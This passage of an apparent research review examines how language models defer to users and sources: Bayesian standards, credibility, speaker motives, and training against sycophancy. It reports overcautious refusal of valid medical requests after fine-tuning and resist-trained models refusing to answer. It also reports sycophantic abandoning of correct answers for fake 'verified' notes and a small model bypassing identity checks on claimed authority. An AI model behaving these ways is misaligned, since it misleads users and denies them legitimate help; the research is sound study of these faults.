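| Qwen3 8B | Questions with claims | 67 | 65 |

Training on questions with added claims made both models much more resistant than training on plain questions did. Fine-tuning examples can therefore change deference a great deal, even when no judge compares answers. If a developer's examples nearly always show the assistant accepting the text it is given, fine-tuning on them could plausibly make a model more deferential.

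After the training, Qwen3 adopted only 65% of right claims, down from 92%. Models that other researchers trained against sycophancy behaved similarly. Qwen3 still became better overall at telling right claims from wrong ones, because its resistance to wrong claims rose more than its acceptance of right ones fell. It also did about as well as before on two general tests. But the training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the skill may not carry over to web pages about other subjects.

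Telling Qwen3 8B to answer only from its own knowledge had a smaller effect when the model reasoned first. With the instruction, it kept its correct answers 57% of the time, up from 45% without it, and it accepted correct claims about as often as before.

### Has anyone isolated helpfulness?

Yang and colleagues, Huang and Cai, and Li and colleagues (in their study of base models and assistants) all compared one released checkpoint with another. Such comparisons can show when a change appeared, but they can't show that training for helpfulness caused it, because the developers also taught the model mathematics, programming, safety rules and the format of a conversation between checkpoints. The experiments with swapped labels, added claims and an internal penalty each changed one thing, but none changed how helpful the model was trained to be.

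Blank and colleagues' experiments with teacher models come fairly close to testing helpfulness training, because much of that training consists of choosing the better of two answers. In the Qwen3 pair, the better model also gave in more often. In the OLMo 2 family, the 32-billion-parameter model has more knowledge than the 7-billion-parameter one but gives in less often, 27% of the time against 46%. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 to prefer the larger model's answers, OLMo 3 still gave in about 12% of the time. When they trained it to prefer the smaller model's answers, the rate rose to 18%.

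In that pair, learning from a more yielding teacher made the model give in more, but learning from better answers didn't. However, two small Llama models gave in about equally often, and training OLMo 3 to prefer the larger one's answers still raised its rate to 22%. Something besides how often the teachers give in must therefore matter too, possibly the quality of their answers.

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher studied warmth, a quality many people want in an assistant, by training models on replies rewritten to sound warmer (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). The rewriting instructions were to add empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend while keeping every factual detail and about the same length. The models trained on these replies made more errors and agreed more with users'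 false beliefs.

The training was meant to change only the manner of the replies, so its effects are better evidence about cause than any comparison of released checkpoints. They also fit the stage-by-stage results, in which fine-tuning made models far more validating. As in Blank and colleagues' experiments, the models picked up a habit that the examples weren't supposed to contain. They may have extended the instruction to validate people's feelings to people's beliefs as well.

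But warmth is only one part of helpfulness, and developers who define helpfulness as serving someone's long-term interests would not count comforting agreement as helpful. The experiment also measured agreement with users, which may not predict deference to other sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's results suggest that a model that does more of one may also do more of the other, but Li and colleagues found that post-training can move the two in different directions. Researchers could test whether warmth training increases deference to other sources by showing a warm model and the original model the same false note from a "verified source" and counting how often each abandons a correct answer.

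## Do models weigh credibility as people do, and as the evidence warrants?

Even if warmth training made a model follow a "verified source" more often, the model wouldn't necessarily be worse, because some sources deserve to be followed. Judging whether a model defers too much requires knowing how much deference the evidence justifies. Bayes' rule gives one standard and human behaviour gives another, although people don't always follow Bayes' rule either.

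### When should a model change its answer?

Suppose a model gives option A on a four-option question a probability of 90% and splits the other 10% evenly between B, C and D. Its odds for A over B are 27 to 1, which is ln 27, or about 3.3, in log-odds. A source that worked independently then names B.

Let r be the share of such questions that the source gets right. If B is correct, the source names it with probability r. If A is correct, the source names B only when it makes a mistake and that mistake happens to be B. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, the probability of this is (1 − r) ÷ 3. The source therefore deserves a push of

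push = ln[3r ÷ (1 − r)]

For a source that is right 75% of the time, the ratio in brackets is 9. The model's lead should shrink from 27:1 to 3:1, which lowers the probability of A from 90% to about 71%, so the model should keep its answer. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 27, which exactly cancels the lead. The model should therefore switch only if the source's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in A, which is 90% here. Under the same assumptions, this rule holds for any number of options.

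This assumes that the model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Post-training makes models' probabilities much more extreme without making their answers much more accurate, so a model that is 90% confident might be right only 75% of the time. In that case, it should follow a source that is right 80% of the time.

A source must be more reliable to justify a switch when mistaken sources tend to give the same answer. On many questions, most people who go wrong choose the same tempting option. If B is that option and every mistaken source picks it, the ratio is only r ÷ (1 − r), and the source has to be right more than 96.4% of the time. Experimenters who suggest the most plausible wrong answer, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did, come close to this case. Sources can also share errors with each other. Two independent sources that are each right 75% of the time have a combined ratio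 of 81, enough to justify a switch. If one copied the other, the ratio is still 9, the same as for one source. The models that followed two copies of a social media table over a government one failed to distinguish copies from independent sources.

The possibility that a claim of reliability is false matters even more. If a note describes its source as right 95% of the time and that description is true, the note's ratio is 57 and the model should switch to the note's answer, B. But if there is a 10% chance that the note is a fake whose writer would have named B regardless of the truth, the ratio drops to about 8 and the model should keep its own answer. Switching is justified only if the chance of such a fake is below about 2%. Anyone can type "verified", so the word alone should seldom overturn an answer held with 90% confidence. A label that the application itself adds, in a channel outsiders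 can't write to, could deserve far more weight.

A high flip rate shows that the model was easy to mislead, but it doesn't by itself prove that the model broke Bayes' rule, because most experiments on deference give the model no information about how accurate the source is.

### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, work without the missing accuracy figure by testing whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with one another. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, how likely some piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true or false, and how likely the outcome is once the evidence is known. The last figure should follow from the others by Bayes' rule. If a model puts the outcome at 50%, and the evidence at 60% if the outcome is true and 20% if it is false, it should raise the outcome to 75% once the evidence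 is known, and an answer of 85% would mean it had over-updated.

The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. The model gave its final estimate with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from someone with a common first name, and with the same opinion from the user. Comparing the last two shows how much more the user's opinion influences the model than the other person's.

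All six models moved further for the user than for a named person, but the difference varied widely. In a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, the named person had a slightly negative effect (−0.08 in log-odds), and switching to "I believe" added 0.62. In GPT-4o-mini, the named person had an effect of 0.32, and switching to "I believe" added only 0.08. The named person had no credentials, so these results are compatible with the finding that experts and reference works outweigh users.

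Atwell and colleagues report that the user's opinion increased the overall departure from Bayes' rule in models that had already over-updated and reduced it in models that had under-updated. The increase is true by arithmetic, since an estimate that is already too high gets worse if it rises further. Their calculation also gives the opinion no weight as evidence. That is too strict when the user may know the situation, so the comparison between the user and the named person is more informative than the error scores.

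### Do models use what they know about sources?

Models can judge a source's standing fairly well when asked. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, had five open models rate websites by their addresses and compared the ratings with PageRank, a Google measure that scores a site by the links it receives from other important sites. The best model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding text from the sites usually made the rankings worse when a model compared several sites at once. When Qwen3-8B rated ten sites together, adding text lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.29. Text did help models separate sites with nearly equal PageRank.

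The same models made poor use of this knowledge when answering questions. Yao, Zhang and Bi wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and gave the models ten web pages for each, from both prominent and obscure sites. The models got 51% to 58% right, not much better than guessing. They got 63% to 77% right when the models first rated the ten addresses and read only the pages from the top-rated sites. Choosing pages by their relevance to the question lowered accuracy in four of the five models.

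Here the models gave authority too little weight. This fits Wan, Wallace and Klein's earlier finding that relevance influenced models more than scholarly style. However, the questions came from areas where obscure sites often spread misinformation, and PageRank measures prominence rather than accuracy. Trusting prominent sites would work less well where the best information is on a specialist's little-known page.

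Models also respond to features of a source that carry no information. In Khurana and colleagues' tests of citations, opening a claim with "According to" and the source was one of the two formats that caused the most errors in five of seven models. Giving just a surname and a year caused the fewest errors in six. Citations from unrelated fields should carry no weight, but in all seven models they caused more errors about legal claims than legal citations did, which is hard to describe as giving a good source slightly too much weight. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, made errors on 7% of legal claims with legal citations and 36% with unrelated ones.

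### Separating judgement from stubbornness

A model can resist every false claim by never changing its mind. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore measure two things separately, using *signal detection theory*, a standard method in psychology for studying yes-or-no decisions. They challenge a model on questions it consistently gets right, where the user argues for a wrong answer, and on questions it consistently gets wrong, where the user argues for the right one. With H as the rate of giving in when the user is right, and F as the rate when the user is wrong,

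discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A model that accepts 80% of good corrections and 50% of bad ones has a discrimination of 0.84 and a reluctance of −0.42. A second model that accepts 50% of good corrections and 20% of bad ones has the same discrimination, but its reluctance is +0.42. A test with only bad corrections would rank the second model far ahead, though it is no better at telling good corrections from bad.

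Of the seven models in the study, only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Citing a source that the model could not look up made five of the seven more likely to give in, and made four worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers. The citations for right answers were real and those for wrong answers were invented, so a model that recognised the real ones should have improved. Stronger wording had little effect.

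Basta and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't prove that a model recognises a valid correction. Models may be less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, and so give up the wrong ones more easily. That would still be useful, and it is roughly how a model should behave under Bayes' rule if it knows nothing about the speaker.

The study also tested the models as customer-support agents that could change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five models never broke the rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers, so models that give in to false claims don't necessarily give in to forbidden requests. Ministral 3B, a small model, broke the rule mostly when the user claimed authority.

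### Do names matter more on hard questions?

In the human experiments, a source's name had the most influence on people who had little reason or ability to think about the arguments. Models seem to behave similarly, since hints swayed Mammen's models most in algebra, where they were nearly guessing. But Bayes' rule predicts the same pattern, because weak evidence is enough to change an answer that was only slightly favored. To show that models rely on names instead of thinking, researchers would have to find that models give the same hint more weight as questions get harder.

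A better parallel is Chaiken and Maheswaran's finding that a credible source makes ambiguous arguments look stronger. In Ni's experiment, crediting a wrong answer to a professor or the session's organiser increased errors more when the answer came with a persuasive argument. The name may have made the argument more convincing. Or the argument alone may have weakened the model's preference for the correct answer, so that adding the name changed more answers. Error rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

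### Do models discount people with something to gain?

The most direct comparison of people and models concerns motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, adapted experiments that psychologists had run on people. In one, two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the two counts. The correct answers are the same for both players, but the first player's pictures are easier. The second player makes a guess, sees a number from the first player, and may then revise the guess. The number is either advice, which could be a deliberate lie, or the first player's real answer, which the second player secretly observes.

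GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, shifted their answers less towards another player's advice than towards an answer they had secretly seen. They also shifted more when the players shared a reward than when the players competed for it, and this difference was larger in the models than in people.

The next experiment compared people and models with a mathematical model of how a rational listener treats an interested speaker. The speaker cares about

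joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

where λ (lambda) runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The probability of a recommendation increases with its expected joint reward, and the listener reasons backwards from the recommendation to the quality of the product.

In a simple example, a product is worth 1 to the buyer if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and recommending it earns the speaker a commission worth 1. Saying nothing is worth 0 to both, and the odds of a recommendation are exp(2 × joint reward). A stranger with a λ of 0.2 would recommend a good product 88% of the time and a bad one 77% of the time, so the recommendation multiplies the odds that the product is good by only 1.15. Without the commission, it would multiply them by 1.5. Even with the commission, a close friend with a λ of 0.9 would recommend a good product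 88% of the time and a bad one 17% of the time, so the friend's recommendation multiplies the odds by 5.2.

Wu and colleagues used scenarios about finance, property and medicine in which four speakers, from a stranger to a romantic partner, recommended something in return for four payments. The models rated how good the recommended option was. In separate conversations, they rated how much they trusted each speaker and how tempting each payment was. The table shows how closely each model's ratings of the option correlated with people's ratings, and with those of a rational listener who shared the model's views of the speakers and payments.

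| Model | Match with people | Match with rational listener |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The top four models discounted speakers who had something to gain much as people do, and their judgments were closer to people's than to the rational listener's. Imitating human text would produce this pattern, because human writing is full of pushy salesmen and trusted friends, along with whatever biases people have about them. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether the skill comes from pretraining or later training. But it is good evidence that training as an assistant doesn't prevent a model from taking a speaker's motives into account.

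The correlations are limited because they reflect only which speakers a model trusts more than others, not how much it trusts them overall. A model that trusted everyone too much could still match people closely. Each model also rated all 16 combinations in a single conversation, which makes the differences between speakers obvious.

DeepSeek-R1's low average combines two very different results. Its match with the rational listener was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it, so in the second role it had stopped taking motives into account. The drop was only about 0.1 in o1 and o3-mini, and the larger models without built-in reasoning showed no such drop. Newer assistants would be worth testing for R1's problem, because they mostly advise users.

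Models did much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the product names, and asked three models about the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the deal's benefit to the channel. The match with the rational listener was below 0.2 for every model and prompt. Adding a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it, to 0.31 at best. The match was closer for short segments than for long ones.

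Long, distracting text probably weakens models' attention to motives, but the drop in correlation exaggerates the effect. Every channel in the sample had a sponsor, so their motives differed much less than those of a stranger on commission and an unpaid partner, and less variation lowers a correlation. An advert also contains details about the product that a sensible viewer would use. In this experiment, Wu and colleagues compared the models only with the rational listener, so it is unknown whether people would have done better.

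### Does more reasoning help?

In the game with the circles, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the other player's number when they reasoned step by step. They moved over 60% of the way in three of four cases, while people moved about a third of the way. Careful thought has the opposite effect in people, making them rely less on who is speaking. The three models trained to reason (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) were also worse than the large ordinary models at taking motives into account.

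The models' larger moves may have been sensible, since the other player had the easier pictures and so was more likely to be right. Wu and colleagues see these moves as a sign of too much trust, but by Mercier's account of advice-taking, the people moved too little.

Reasoning clearly helps when it lets a model check the claim, as it did for Qwen3 8B in mathematics. In the game and the sales scenarios, more thought can't reveal the right answer, because all the useful information is about the speaker. People in the human experiments also had arguments to think about. If models behave as those people did, reasoning should weaken the influence of a name when there is something else to judge by, and the results are consistent with that.

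### Similar answers from different processes

None of this shows that models have a quick mode that follows names and a careful one that weighs arguments. The two-route theory is disputed even for people, and it is harder to apply to models. People put in more effort when the outcome matters more to them, as with the students who might have had to sit the exam. A model that answers with one letter performs the same sequence of computations whether the prompt describes the question as trivial or vital. It can write out reasoning before answering, but the length of that reasoning is a setting or a trained habit, and the text may omit what influenced the answer.

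Wu and colleagues leave open whether models make something like the rational listener's inference or follow rules of thumb that give similar results. A simple rule such as "trust friends, and trust anyone less if money is involved" would rank most of the speakers correctly. The models' failure on real adverts is some evidence that they use rules of thumb that depend on obvious cues, though a model could also use the right method but miss the relevant facts.

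People aren't a perfect standard. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes research in which a Bayesian model best captured how people treated advisers, but also research in which listeners failed to guard against speakers who had anticipated their reasoning. A language model that copied people exactly would have the same weakness.

### Can training teach a model which claims to accept?

Much of the training against sycophancy has made models reject good corrections along with bad ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, were among the first to train models to accept good corrections as well as resist bad ones. Two small models debated trivia questions, writing several possible replies at each turn. The researchers scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to later in the debate. They then used preference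 training to favour the higher-scoring replies, with equal numbers of cases where the model should keep its answer and where it should change it.

The table shows the percentage of correct final answers when another speaker argued against a right answer and when the speaker corrected a wrong one.

| Model | Training | Right answer under attack | Wrong answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27 | 59 |
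| Llama 3.1 8B | Only to resist | 55 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 62 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 55 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Only to accept | 42 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Only to resist | 51 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80 | 69 |

Models trained only to resist lost almost all their ability to accept corrections. In the larger model, this training also failed to protect right answers, partly because some versions learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training improved the results in both columns. If every wrong answer in the first column counts as giving in, balanced training raised the larger model's discrimination on Basta's scale from about 0.4 to 1.3, so its judgement improved.

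Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked at what predicted a change of answer in the smaller trained model. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict 96% of cases. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to compare the plausibility of the two answers, which protects it from being swayed by a confident tone. But a model that compares only plausibility can't recognize when to believe something surprising from a good source, such as a museum's announcement of a new closing time. The training didn't vary the speaker's reliability, so it didn't reward the model for taking reliability into account.

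In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models for letters telling people to avoid a branded drug and take its generic version instead, or the reverse, even though the two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter every time for the generic-to-brand version, although earlier tests had shown that they could match the drugs' brand and generic names. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B to refuse requests based on a false premise, using 300 such requests paired with good refusals.

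On new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. Refusals also rose on other subjects (singers, writers and places). GPT-4o-mini explained the real problem in 79% of cases and Llama in 70%. The other refusals didn't give the right reason, which suggests that the models had partly learned to refuse this kind of request without identifying the problem.

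The results on reasonable requests support that. The researchers wrote 20, some based on real drug recalls, and the trained GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. Refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a medical assistant, though the researchers describe this as a good balance. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely. All 300 training examples were refusals, so training pushed the models in one direction, as it did with Stengel-Eskin's resist-only versions. Despite the title, the study didn't compare models with more and less helpfulness training, so it can't show that helpfulness caused the compliance.

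More recent attempts have had mixed results. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning on questions with right and wrong claims improved overall judgement but somewhat reduced acceptance of corrections. Basta and colleagues instead instructed models, without further training, to treat a user's word as a reason to check again, and to change an answer only if the check or some verifiable content supported the change. The instruction changed how readily most models gave in, but it improved discrimination in only one of the seven.

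Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama 3.2 model to give probabilities consistent with Bayes' rule, whether the prompt contained no opinion, another person's or the user's. After supervised fine-tuning, the extra influence of the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds, while the influence of the other person rose from about zero to 0.66. A version with preference training changed less, but in the same directions. The user's extra influence fell to 0.41, and the other person's influence rose to 0.29. Both versions moved less in total when the user gave an opinion, so they would score better on a test of sycophancy, even though another person's opinion influenced them more than before.
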